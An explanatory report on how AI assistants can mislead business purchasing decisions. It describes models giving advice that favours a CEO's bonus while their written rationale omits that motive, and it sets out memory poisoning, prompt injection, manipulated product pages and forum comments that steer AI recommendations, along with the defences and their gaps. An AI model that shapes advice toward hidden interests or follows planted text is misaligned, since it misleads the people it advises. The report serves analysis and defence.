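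A reviewer who receives only the finished memo can't see any of this. The case for Arden may read the same whether the assistant or the manager chose it, so the reviewer would need the prompt and the earlier conversation to tell who did.

### Preferences that come with the model

Some biases appear in a model's recommendations whatever the user writes. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked leading models to choose between opposing strategies on seven business questions. The models mostly chose differentiation (selling something distinctive) over commoditization (selling a standard product), using AI to assist workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. Levina writes that across thousands of simulations, models chose the same fashionable strategies almost uniformly, regardless of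 context. According to a summary in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, detailed company descriptions reduced the bias only modestly.

A likely reason is that business writing praises distinctive products far more often than cheap, standard ones. The same imbalance could lead a model to favour particular suppliers. If the trade press has covered Arden for 40 years while Corvo has a two-page website, a model will have been trained on much more text about Arden, some of it written by Arden's marketing department. However, Romasanta and colleagues tested strategies rather than brands, so their results don't show how large a bias towards particular suppliers might be.

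Models may also favour text that resembles their own output. Suppose Brandt drafts its bid with the same model that the pump manufacturer uses to rank bids. The model could then rank Brandt's bid above one with better terms because Brandt's wording resembles its own.

The company that provides the assistant may have a commercial interest in its recommendations, because it sells advertising, earns commission on purchases, or makes software that competes with the products being compared. Such a tie is a reason to check the advice, but doesn't prove bias. If the provider labels a paid placement, the buyer can at least discount it. But the buyer can't tell from the answer whether a commercial tie affected which documents the assistant retrieved or which suppliers it mentioned first. Finding out would require seeing the provider's ranking rules and contracts, which providers have little reason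 to publish.

A built-in preference is hard to spot because the memo can still include reasons specific to the firm. It might recommend differentiation because the manufacturer has skilled engineers, and a reviewer could confirm that they are skilled. But a competitor without such engineers might get the same recommendation with a different reason attached. The preference only becomes visible when someone compares answers across firms, or changes the facts and asks again.

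### An accurate answer to the wrong question

A system can avoid all of these faults and still optimise something the firm doesn't want. The bearings forecast, for example, covers only how often each supplier is late (4% of the time for Arden and 7% for Brandt). Suppose late deliveries arrive 20 days late on average from Arden and 2 days late from Brandt. The expected delay per delivery is then 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 days for Arden and 0.07 × 2 = 0.14 days for Brandt. Both percentages are correct, but a firm whose factory stops when it runs out of bearings should prefer Brandt. The reviewer would see only the two percentages, and would need the delivery records to discover the problem.

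A language model can also pick up a target from documents it happens to read. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models how much of a planned investment a fictional company should fund. The prompt included a document showing that the CEO would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, the company was on course to beat this target by $40,000. In the other half, it was on course to miss by $30,000, so cutting a $75,000 research programme would secure the bonus. The researchers told each model that it reported to the CEO, the board or an external auditor, and instructed all of them to be objective.

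When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the CEO increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget. Part of the increase may be a reasonable response to a shortfall, since models reporting to the auditor also increased theirs by 4.3 points, but So and Imas attribute the remaining 3.8 points to the reporting line.

That main comparison is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.065, one-sided). A follow-up with four of the models is more convincing. The model always reported to the CEO, and the researchers changed only who would receive the bonus. The cuts increased by 12.2 points when the bonus would go to the CEO and by 4.2 points when it would go to another executive. In the main experiment, the bonus also made no detectable difference to equipment purchases, which don't affect operating income.

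Only five of the eight models cut significantly more when their CEO's bonus was at risk. The exceptions were OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (Imas works at Google DeepMind). After pilot runs, So and Imas chose a mix of more and less responsive models, and firms now have newer models available. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to how any particular assistant will behave.

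This bias can also oppose the one that Romasanta and colleagues found. A general preference for the long term would lead a model to recommend keeping the research programme, while giving weight to the CEO's bonus would lead it to recommend cutting the programme. A firm can't correct for both biases by assuming that AI advice always leans the same way.

In one trial that So and Imas reproduce, the model calculated in its reasoning trace, which the CEO didn't receive, that ending the programme would secure the bonus. It then wrote that the bonus shouldn't be the main reason for the decision. Its rationale for the CEO left out both points and recommended ending the programme because the lead chemist had left and the money already spent was a sunk cost. So and Imas caution that the two texts don't establish why they differ. However, when the bonus was at risk, 41% of the rationales that models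 wrote for the auditor mentioned it. AI developers test whether their models mislead the people they advise.

A board member who read only the rationale for the CEO would see ordinary business reasons. Sometimes the recommended amount might give her a clue, but only if she knew the terms of the CEO's bonus. Funding the research programme at $45,000 instead of $75,000 saves exactly the missing $30,000. When the bonus was at risk, 9.7% of the research recommendations to the CEO fell between $40,000 and $50,000, compared with 2.2% when it wasn't.

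### Checks that repeat the mistake

A firm might respond to these problems by using AI to check the AI's recommendations. How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail on the same cases. A check that misses 10% of wrong recommendations lets through 100 of every 1,000. Three such checks would together let through only about one if they failed independently, but still 100 if they all ran on one model and missed the same cases.

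Real checks probably fall in between. Suppose the model can never recognise 50 of the 1,000 errors and misses some of the others at random. One check then lets through 100 errors, two let through about 53, and three about 50. The third check catches very few additional errors, although the file now shows three approvals.

Buying the second check from a different provider may not make it independent. Romasanta and colleagues found the same strategic preferences across leading models, so a second assistant could endorse the first one's fashionable strategy for the same bad reason. Firms that compete with each other may also all receive that strategy. (When competitors take prices from a shared system, competition law can become an issue too, as it did for landlords who used RealPage's rent recommendations.)

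Seeing the first answer may also sway the checking model. In the experiment by Seo and colleagues, a wrong opinion attributed to ChatGPT lowered models' accuracy, although they gave it less weight than one attributed to an expert. A check is more independent if the checking model answers the question before it sees the first model's recommendation.

AI checks can still be useful. *The Price of Agreement* reports that filtering the input with another language model recovered some of the accuracy lost to misleading personal context. That is a narrower task than judging whether a whole memo seems right.

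In September 2026 Anthropic published a prominent example of AI assessing AI, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

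Anthropic discloses in its post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make these ratings. The Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published in The Business Times, omits this caveat, so an executive who read only that story would have no reason to question the raters. According to Mint, AI either collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, so Anthropic's models were mostly rating work in which Claude had taken part. The index would be too high if the models overrated AI contributions, and too low if they overlooked help that left no written trace. The 26% figure may be accurate, but outsiders can't tell because they see only the scale and the percentages, not the Slack messages and other internal records behind them.

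Human ratings of a sample would help settle this. So and Imas had two people read 100 of their models' responses, and their readings of the recommended amounts matched the automated scores almost perfectly. So and Imas used AI judges to label how the models justified their advice. Agreement on these labels was lower, with a kappa between 0.56 and 0.74 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even perfect agreement between AI judges wouldn't prove that the labels were right, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

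## How can an outsider change what an AI system recommends?

An AI system can give bad advice without being attacked, but an outsider can also cause it to do so on purpose. In the bearings example, suppose Arden is willing to cheat to win the contract. It would have to get past passwords, spending limits and payment checks to steal money from the pump manufacturer, but it only has to write something the assistant will read to change the assistant's advice. If this works, the purchasing manager signs the contract with her own authority, and the manufacturer pays Arden's valid invoices for real bearings.

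The attack can be worthwhile even if it usually fails. If the contract would earn Arden $400,000 in profit, raising its chance of winning from 30% to 40% is worth $40,000 on average, and posting a few paragraphs online costs almost nothing. Other firms' assistants may also read those paragraphs. However, Arden can only influence the decision, because the manager can still reject the advice.

### Where outside text gets in

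Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an AI system treats as an instruction. Arden could hide a sentence in its bid that tells any AI reader to rank it first. An outsider can also change the recommendation by supplying false or one-sided evidence, without giving any instruction.

The earliest point at which an outsider can intervene is a model's training data. *AlignPoison* (2026) simulates an attack on the training data of generative recommenders, which generate the items they recommend. The attack needs extensive access to query the target system, and the experiments used public datasets rather than a live service. For a supplier, influencing a general-purpose assistant through its training data would be slow and uncertain, because the supplier can't know which text the assistant's provider will use or when.

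Documents that the assistant retrieves while answering are much easier to reach. Arden writes its own bid and website, can post on public forums, and can email the manager. If the assistant searches her mailbox, the email becomes part of its evidence. Connected tools, such as a supplier database, can also return text that an outsider wrote.

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what an assistant stores between conversations. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) lists several routes into memory, including direct access, the user's own queries and files, outside content, and contact with other AI agents. Only direct access requires the attacker to break into the memory itself. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how text from an untrusted tool can end up in memory during an agent's normal work. Unlike a poisoned web page, which affects only the answers that draw on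 it, a poisoned memory can affect conversations long after the user has closed the page.

### The companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that ordinary companies were already attempting recommendation poisoning, which is memory poisoning used for promotion. Most attempts used a website button with a label such as "Summarize with AI".

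Some "Summarize with AI" buttons link to an assistant such as ChatGPT, with a prompt written by a company included in the link. When someone clicks, the assistant opens in that person's own account and runs the prompt. In it, the company asks for the promised summary but also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source for future conversations. If the assistant complies, it stores this as though it were the user's own preference. The user can see the prompt in the chat window, but in screenshots from The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, the assistant is already answering by then.

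Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one was a security vendor. The companies targeted several assistants, including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The most aggressive prompts tried to store a full sales pitch, with product features and selling points. This didn't take much skill, because free tools supply the code for the buttons.

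Microsoft imagines a chief financial officer who clicks a summary button on a blog post. The click plants a claim in the officer's AI assistant that Relecloud, a fictitious company, is the best provider for enterprise investments. Weeks later, the officer asks the assistant to research cloud infrastructure vendors. It strongly recommends Relecloud, and the firm commits millions to a multi-year contract. The officer has forgotten the click by then and has no reason to connect it to the recommendation.

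This story is hypothetical. A firm spending millions would normally get competing quotes and involve more than one person, but a poisoned assistant could still influence which vendors the firm asks for quotes.

The study is good evidence that companies are trying to poison assistants' memories, but not that they have succeeded. It didn't measure how often assistants stored the planted instructions, how often these changed a later recommendation, or whether anyone bought something because of them. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in Copilot. It doesn't say how many links it reviewed or how many people clicked them. The 50 prompts probably undercount what companies were trying, since a search of email traffic misses buttons that appear only on websites. Microsoft also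 sells the security software it recommends for finding these links.

### How often does a planted memory change the advice?

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured success directly, using a different delivery route. In their tests, a user gives an assistant a document or web page that contains text designed to plant a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The attacker can't see the memory and isn't present in later conversations. For the attack to work, the assistant has to store the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation, and let it affect the answer:

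chance of success = chance of storing × chance of retrieval once stored × chance of use once retrieved

When GPT-5.5 controlled its own memory, it stored false memories about preferences and behaviour 99.8% of the time. If the later question was on a related topic, the memory software retrieved the planted entry 92% of the time, and a retrieved entry affected the conversation 54% of the time. Multiplying these three rates gives about 50%. Across the six models, the measured rate for all three steps together was 41% to 74% for related questions, but at most 1% for unrelated ones. A planted preference for Relecloud would therefore rarely affect a conversation until someone asked about cloud vendors.

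These high rates came from attack text that one AI model wrote and improved using another model's feedback. When the models managed their own memory, a cruder attack that put the false memory in a fake user review worked less than 5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It worked 62% to 79% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures don't apply directly to the summary buttons, because a button's prompt arrives as the user's own request rather than inside a document.

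Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of the 25 planted the intended memory on each site. They picked the 25 from attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiments, so the result shows that real products are vulnerable but not how often a new attack would work.

The software around the model also affects the risk. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a setup based on Claude's or Gemini's. *MemoryDojo* (2026) likewise found that the effect of poisoned memory on later tasks varied substantially between memory systems. A firm therefore can't infer its risk from the name of the model it uses.

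### One rewritten page can promote a flawed product

A seller can influence a recommendation without using the assistant's memory if the assistant reads the seller's page while answering. Rewriting web content so that AI systems show it more prominently is called generative engine optimization (GEO). *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GEO can make an assistant recommend a product that doesn't meet the user's needs.

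The researchers built 600 shopping cases covering six types of product, including office chairs and software that transcribes meetings. In each test, they rewrote one source controlled by the seller of a product that was not the best match and often broke one of the user's requirements. For example, they might write that the cheapest plan includes single sign-on (one company login for several applications) when the pricing page shows that it doesn't. All other sources stayed truthful. As a control, they also wrote an honest version of the same source in the same format.

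The table shows how often the promoted product reached the model's top three, averaged over eight realistic kinds of manipulation. In the last column, the model had to check important claims against all the sources before ranking.

| Model | Honest page | Manipulated page | Manipulated page, with claims checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
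| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger and more recent model, was only slightly more resistant, with an increase from 4.6% to 72.6%.

A good product usually remained in the list. With Gemma, the top three included at least one of the best matches 68% of the time under attack and 71% with the honest page. But the first product broke at least one of the user's requirements 76% of the time under attack, up from 17%. The manipulation would therefore do most harm to a manager who picks the first product without reading further.

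The models often seem to have overlooked the product's flaw. When Gemma's answer did not identify the flaw, the product reached the top three 93% of the time. When the answer did identify it, the product still reached the top three 59% of the time, so a memo can mention a serious problem and recommend the product anyway.

These rates are for cases where the assistant has already found the seller's page. That is realistic for a bid, which the manager supplies herself, but the assistant may not find a page on the open web among many others. GPT-5.5 also wrote the manipulated pages and labelled which products met the user's needs, although the researchers had people audit 60 of the cases.

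### Getting the page in front of the assistant

Deep-research agents are assistants that run many web searches and write a report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that different questions on one topic often lead these agents to the same few pages on Reddit, YouTube and similar sites. An attacker who can't predict an agent's searches can still look for these pages and add a comment to influence the agent's report.

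The researchers tested this attack on three open-source agents that used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to write the reports. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search results before the agent received them, without changing the live web. The altered page came up in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. For the agent Co-STORM, the page came up in 61% of runs and the report mentioned the name in 51% of those cases, so the attack succeeded in about 31% of all reports.

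The attack's success depended heavily on the topic. Agents that saw the planted text recommended an invented alternative to the roadside-assistance company AAA 67% to 100% of the time, but recommended an invented cryptocurrency only 0% to 30% of the time. The attack also fails for topics where forum pages seldom come up. Recommendations for industrial bearings may be fairly safe for this reason, but those for business software may not be, because people often discuss it on forums.

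Zhang and colleagues counted which sources commercial agents cite. They did not attack these agents, because that would have meant posting false content online. Sites where anyone can post supplied 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% from OpenAI Deep Research, so the two may differ greatly in how exposed they are to such attacks.

An attacker could also try to influence what the agent looks for. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) tests an attack that uses three new web pages, including a laboratory report and a technical explanation of a metric on which the promoted product leads by a wide margin. None of the pages contains instructions to an AI. In the bearings example, Arden might publicise an obscure measure of low-speed noise, hoping the assistant will decide to compare all three suppliers on it.

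### How large are the effects on rankings?

Other experiments find much smaller effects than Wen and colleagues did. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, compared 15 methods of promoting an item in a list, using four language models, all small or older. They measured how far each item moved:

rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

An item that rises from fifth to second in a list of ten has a rank gain of 3/9, or 0.33. On the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, the best method gained 0.18 on average and moved 24% of items to first place. It tried many additions and kept those the ranking model favoured. Asking another AI to improve the whole description, without testing it on the ranking model, gained 0.13 and moved 22% to first place.

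Attacks that used the model's internal weights to construct the added text were weaker, at 0.03 or less. One of these came from *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), which had reported that short additions to product text could raise a chosen item's ranking. Nimase and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know the platform's exact ranking prompt, as an outsider normally wouldn't.

The test procedure can also inflate an attack's apparent strength. The same texts from an attack called StealthRank gained 0.25 with that attack's original evaluation script but only 0.05 under the benchmark's shared procedure. Two of the benchmark's authors had helped create StealthRank, so they had little reason to understate its strength.

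Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report effects between these extremes in *SCI-Defense*. They attacked GPT-4o-mini with fake reviews and fake product analyses, revising each text up to five times until the promoted item ranked first. Without an attack, the promoted item was in the top three 17% of the time. This rose to 47% with a fake analysis and 67% with a fake review. One fake review moved a car engine hose from tenth place to first, partly by criticising rival products by name.

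The studies differ in their models, lists and measures of success, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The effects in *SafeGEO* were probably larger partly because its manipulations targeted the requirement a product failed, whereas most rewrites in *GEO-Bench* changed only the style of a description. A supplier can do the same after reading the requirements in the buyer's tender documents. None of these ranking experiments attacked the strongest commercial assistants, which may be harder to manipulate.

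### Hidden instructions are rare and mostly crude

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases for giving instructions to AI systems. They confirmed such instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. Including two further sources, they found 15,387 instructions. Many were attempts by website owners to protect their content or identify AI visitors. Only 1,040 promoted a product or other content, and 48 promoted a job candidate.

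In 5,200 trials, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing these instructions. The models obeyed at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the text kept the page's structure, the models obeyed between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time. The search could find only wording similar to phrases the researchers already knew, so it would have missed subtler attacks. Still, a supplier that copies a well-known trick into its website will probably achieve very little, and a firm should worry more about plausible pages with misleading evidence.

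### Where does marketing end and manipulation begin?

Companies have good reasons to write for AI readers. A clear table of prices and specifications helps an assistant as much as it helps a buyer. In *SafeGEO*, the honest rewrites barely changed how often Gemma promoted a flawed product.

The makers of the summary-button tools describe them as marketing. According to Microsoft, they advertise an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimization, means improving a site's position in search results). A button that offers only a summary but also changes how the assistant answers future questions is deceptive, even if the company really is a trustworthy source. The makers could argue that the user chose to click, can read the prompt and can delete the memory later, but the user didn't ask for that change.

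Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that installs itself without clear consent and keeps showing advertisements. Providers that sell advertising also have a commercial reason to object, because a company that can plant a recommendation for free has less reason to buy a labelled advertisement. The Decoder notes that when OpenAI launched its advertising programme, it promised never to mix advertisements with ChatGPT's answers.

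Security researchers disagree about whether ordinary persuasive writing counts as an attack. Nimase and colleagues label rewriting a description in a more authoritative style "white-hat", meaning legitimate, although it worked better than several of the attacks they tested. Wen and colleagues count it as an attack if a seller disguises its page as an independent buyer's guide or obscures the user's actual needs with barely relevant praise. Yu and colleagues look for pressure tactics, such as piling up endorsements or disparaging named competitors.

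False claims about a product are misrepresentation whether a person or a model reads them, but favourable material that is true and irrelevant is harder to condemn. One manipulation in *SafeGEO* used only popularity, awards and prominent formatting, and it put flawed products in Gemma's top three 79% of the time. An experienced buyer might ignore an award that has nothing to do with her requirements. A firm therefore needs protection even from some text that it couldn't reasonably fault a supplier for writing.

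### What each defence covers

| Defence | Entry points it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from content | Documents, web pages, emails, tool results | Misleading evidence, and prompts that run as the user's own request |
| Filtering suspicious text | The same, plus ready-made prompts | Fluent text and unfamiliar wording |
| Visible and erasable memory | Stored memory | Planted entries that look like real preferences |
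| Source allow-lists | Web pages and other retrieved documents | False claims from approved sources |
| Hunting for suspicious links | Links in email and workplace chat | Links opened elsewhere, and instructions inside documents |
| Comparing answers with a clean session | Stored memory | Bad sources that both sessions read |

None of these defences lets a firm inspect a provider's training data.

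**Separating instructions from content** means marking outside text as untrusted and telling the model not to follow any instructions in it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a version that also told models not to form memories from marked text. It cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 stored false preferences from 99.8% to 4.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 64% to zero. But GPT-5.4 still stored 70% of them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 79%. A different defence, an optimised warning, held Kimi K2.6's rate to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when the researchers let the attack adapt to the warning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection probably can't be eliminated.

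Separation doesn't help against summary buttons, because their prompts arrive as the user's own instructions. It also does little against misleading evidence. When Wen and colleagues told models to ignore instructions in the sources, flawed products reached Gemma's top three 77% of the time, compared with 80% without this defence. Checking claims against all the sources before ranking worked much better, as the earlier table shows, but it can expose a false claim only if another source contradicts it.

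**Filters** look for signs of manipulation in the text itself. The detector by Yu and colleagues uses a language model to judge whether a listing is written to inform buyers or to influence the ranking system. On their test set of mostly product listings, it caught 90% of fake analyses and 96% of fake reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. On ordinary web passages, it caught only 50% of fake analyses and 77% of fake reviews. The detector deliberately doesn't judge whether claims are true, so a false claim written in a calm, factual tone can pass.

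When manipulation is rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag more honest listings than manipulated ones. If 10 of 10,000 listings are manipulated, a filter with a 90% catch rate and a 1.2% false-alarm rate would flag 9 manipulated listings and about 120 honest ones. A firm that automatically excluded everything flagged would mostly exclude honest suppliers.

Filters also miss different kinds of manipulation. In *GEO-Bench*, a list of promotional words flagged 74% of the descriptions that an AI had improved overall but only 19% of those with added statistics. A language-model judge flagged 31% and 74%, respectively. Using both catches more manipulation but also causes more false alarms.

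Users can find and delete planted entries if the assistant's memory is visible to them, and Microsoft recommends checking it regularly. However, an entry naming a website as the user's preferred source looks the same whether the user or the website put it there. Deleting the entry also doesn't correct memos the assistant has already written. A tool could block suspicious memories before storing them, but *MemPoison* (2026) reports that existing defences of this kind become much less effective against attacks more complex than direct corruption.

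**An allow-list** restricts the assistant to sources that the firm has approved. Zhang and colleagues blocked their own attack by excluding sites where anyone can post, but this made the reports worse because forums sometimes hold useful experience that official pages leave out. An allow-list also can't exclude Arden's bid, which the manager has to read. Approving a whole website may also let in strangers' comments.

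**Link hunting** means searching a business's traffic for links that open an AI assistant with a prewritten prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Microsoft has published searches for email, Teams messages and recorded clicks. A match shows that a link reached an employee, and perhaps that someone clicked it, but not that the assistant stored anything. An outside company can avoid detection by wording its prompts differently, and the search misses clicks on personal phones that the business doesn't monitor.

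The manager could ask the same question in a **clean session**, a conversation without stored memory, and see whether the assistant still recommends Arden. These experiments did not test this defence, which is inferred from how memory works, but the results of Pulipaka and colleagues suggest how to use it. The manager should ask the real purchasing question, because a planted memory seldom surfaces when the topic is unrelated. A single comparison isn't enough, because a false memory stored by GPT-5.5 affected only about half of the later conversations on a related topic. Answers also vary by chance, so she would need to repeat the question several times in both kinds of session before attributing a difference to memory.

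Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This can reveal a strange source, but it is a weak test on its own. When Wen and colleagues required models to give reasons and citations for their top choices, flawed products reached the top three less often with Gemma but more often with Qwen and Devstral. The manager learns more by opening the cited sources and checking who wrote them.

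## Who is answerable when a person approves what the AI proposed?

When an AI recommendation leads to a bad contract, the easiest person to blame is whoever signed it, which in the bearings example is the purchasing manager. She had the authority to reject Arden, and nobody can discipline the assistant. But she may have had no way to tell that the advice was wrong, and the people who could have known may never have to explain themselves.

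### What accountability involves

In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a boss, a client, a regulator or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Deloitte's dealings with its Australian client had all of these elements. The client demanded an explanation for the false references, disputed part of the answer, and got some of its money back.

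An assistant can produce an explanation, often more fluently than a manager could. But Hill (2026) argues in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that explaining on request is different from holding an accountable position, accepting evaluation or providing a remedy.

An accountability gap exists when a decision causes harm and nobody both controlled the decision and has to answer for it. A firm can discipline someone and still have this gap if that person had little control over what happened.

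Suppose an analyst at the pump manufacturer runs the assistant and briefs the manager. The assistant's memo recommends Arden "provided that its quality certificate covers the factory making these bearings". The analyst shortens this to "Arden is certified and offers the best terms", and the manager signs. The certificate covers a different factory. The bearings wear out early, and replacing them in customers' pumps costs the manufacturer $600,000.

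| Party | What it controls | What it can know | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and general behaviour of the model | Error rates on its own tests | That someone is using the model to choose bearings |
| Vendor of the assistant | Search, memory and default settings | Faults that its customers report | Whether Arden's certificate fits the order |
| Data owner | Which supplier files the assistant can read | That a file is old or unchecked | Which memo will rely on it |
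| Configuring team | Standing instructions and the memo template | How the template treats conditions | What an analyst later cuts |
| Analyst | The question and the briefing | The full memo and its sources | Why the model produced that ranking |
| Approver | The signature, and requests for more evidence | The briefing, and any file she has time to open | What the briefing left out |
| Board | Budgets, staffing, rules and bonuses | Summary reports and known incidents | The grounds for one contract |

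The analyst could see the condition but had no authority to choose a supplier. The manager had the authority but never saw the condition.

### Too many people to ask

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Everyone in the example did something defensible. The analyst cut the condition because managers complain about long briefings, the manager trusted a competent analyst, and the configuring team built a template with one line for the recommendation because the business asked for that. If the board asks who caused the loss, each can truthfully point to someone else.

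Consultants and committees create the same problem, but AI adds companies outside the firm and rules that nobody owns. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, call the burden of such rules "rule debt". A firm's purchasing rules used to sit in systems with approval workflows and audit logs. Now an employee can give an AI tool an instruction for ranking suppliers, and that instruction has no formal owner, version history or test record. Hydari and Muzaffar developed the idea for agents and illustrated it but did not test it. An assistant that only advises can accumulate instructions the same way. If a forgotten instruction made the assistant treat any certificate on file as valid, the firm might not find out who wrote the instruction.

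Some firms give AI systems job titles and a place on the organisation chart. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group tested this practice in a randomized experiment and found that managers review an AI's work less carefully once they think of it as a coworker. A job title makes the AI look like someone who can share the blame, but it doesn't give the firm another person who can answer questions about a decision.

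### The approver as a crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Taking the blame protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

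A manager who approves an AI's recommendation can easily be blamed for errors she had little chance to catch. The vendor's terms may tell users to verify every output, and the manufacturer's policy may state that a human makes the final decision. Both direct blame towards her, but neither ensures that she has the full memo or an extra hour to read it.

However, people don't always blame the nearest human. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes a 2019 experiment at a German university in which participants could delegate a task that affected someone else's pay to a machine or human agent, depending on the treatment. The affected person then decided how to reward the one responsible. When the outcome was bad, delegators fared better if their machine agent had caused it than if they had caused it themselves, but delegating to a human agent gave them no such protection.

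Elish's account and this result may apply to people in different positions. The delegators had chosen to use a machine and could use it to avoid blame, whereas the person in a crumple zone is usually someone further down who inherited the system. In a firm, the executive who bought the assistant might escape blame while the manager who followed its advice is held responsible. This is a guess, because the experiment did not include both roles.

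### Caveats that disappear on the way up

The lost condition about Arden's certificate is an example of what Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Huddersfield, calls qualification attrition. As advice passes from one stage to the next, it can lose assumptions, uncertainty, sources, dissent or conditions that matter to the decision. In Hill's example, an analysis supports, with moderate confidence, the conclusion that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. By the time this conclusion reaches the executive, it has become "analysis identifies Option A as optimal".

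A caveat can be lost before it reaches the approver even when no single summariser is especially careless. Suppose a memo is summarised three times, and each summary has an 80% chance of keeping a particular caveat. If those chances are independent, the caveat reaches the approver only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Hill calls the result a formation–authorisation gap, which is the difference between the grounds a sound commitment needs and those the person authorising it can still find, understand and challenge. The gap doesn't depend on how long the document is, since a one-page summary can keep the decisive condition and a 60-page report can make it hard to find. It doesn't depend on how explainable the model is either. An analyst can remove the caveats from a fully transparent model's output, while an opaque model may come with test results and known limits that the approver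 can use.

This differs from automation bias because the manager may trust the analyst and the assistant exactly as much as they deserve and still sign a contract on inadequate grounds. Training her to be more sceptical of AI would not restore the missing condition.

Hill's account is a theory that combines existing research. It does not measure how often caveats disappear, or whether AI summaries lose more of them than human summaries do. Hill accepts that the process existed before AI, but suggests that AI makes it worse by producing more intermediate documents that look complete, and producing them faster.

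An experiment could give approvers summaries of the same analysis, some with the caveats and some without. Researchers would then ask the approvers to name the main grounds and limits of the recommendation, and compare their answers with the original record. People should write some of the summaries, to show what difference AI authorship makes.

Hill's prediction that losing more caveats widens the gap is nearly true by definition, so confirming it would teach us little. A riskier prediction is that a wider gap makes firms more likely to act on inadequate grounds, even when the analysis is equally good and everyone has relied on it appropriately. Hill concedes that if this proved false, the theory might be no more than a useful synthesis. Hill also predicts that giving approvers the missing grounds, while keeping their power to intervene, reduces accountability risk more than adding another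 nominal signature. A firm could roughly gauge its own problem by taking 50 old briefings and counting how many conditions in the original memos reached the person who signed.

### What happens to people who disagree with the AI?

An approver who has seen every caveat may still follow a recommendation because departing from it could hurt her. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the recommendation as a default, with a penalty for departing from it. One example is a judge reluctant to overrule an algorithm's high-risk assessment of a defendant.

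Mirko Kremer of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, with Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam of ESMT Berlin, studied this in a lab experiment. Decision-makers received a recommendation from a model and could follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then paid them a bonus. Depending on the condition, a manager could see all, one or none of the recommendations.

Managers paid lower bonuses to people who did not follow the AI's advice, even when this led to a better outcome, according to the researchers' press release, *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice* (ResponseSource). A blog post on the research, *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, adds that managers were especially likely to penalise an override that turned out badly.

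The press release doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the bonus cuts, so the penalty could have been trivial or severe. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) and TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* repeat the finding and add little, so they don't count as independent confirmation. A lab experiment also can't establish the press release's conclusion that many organisations rely too heavily on AI.

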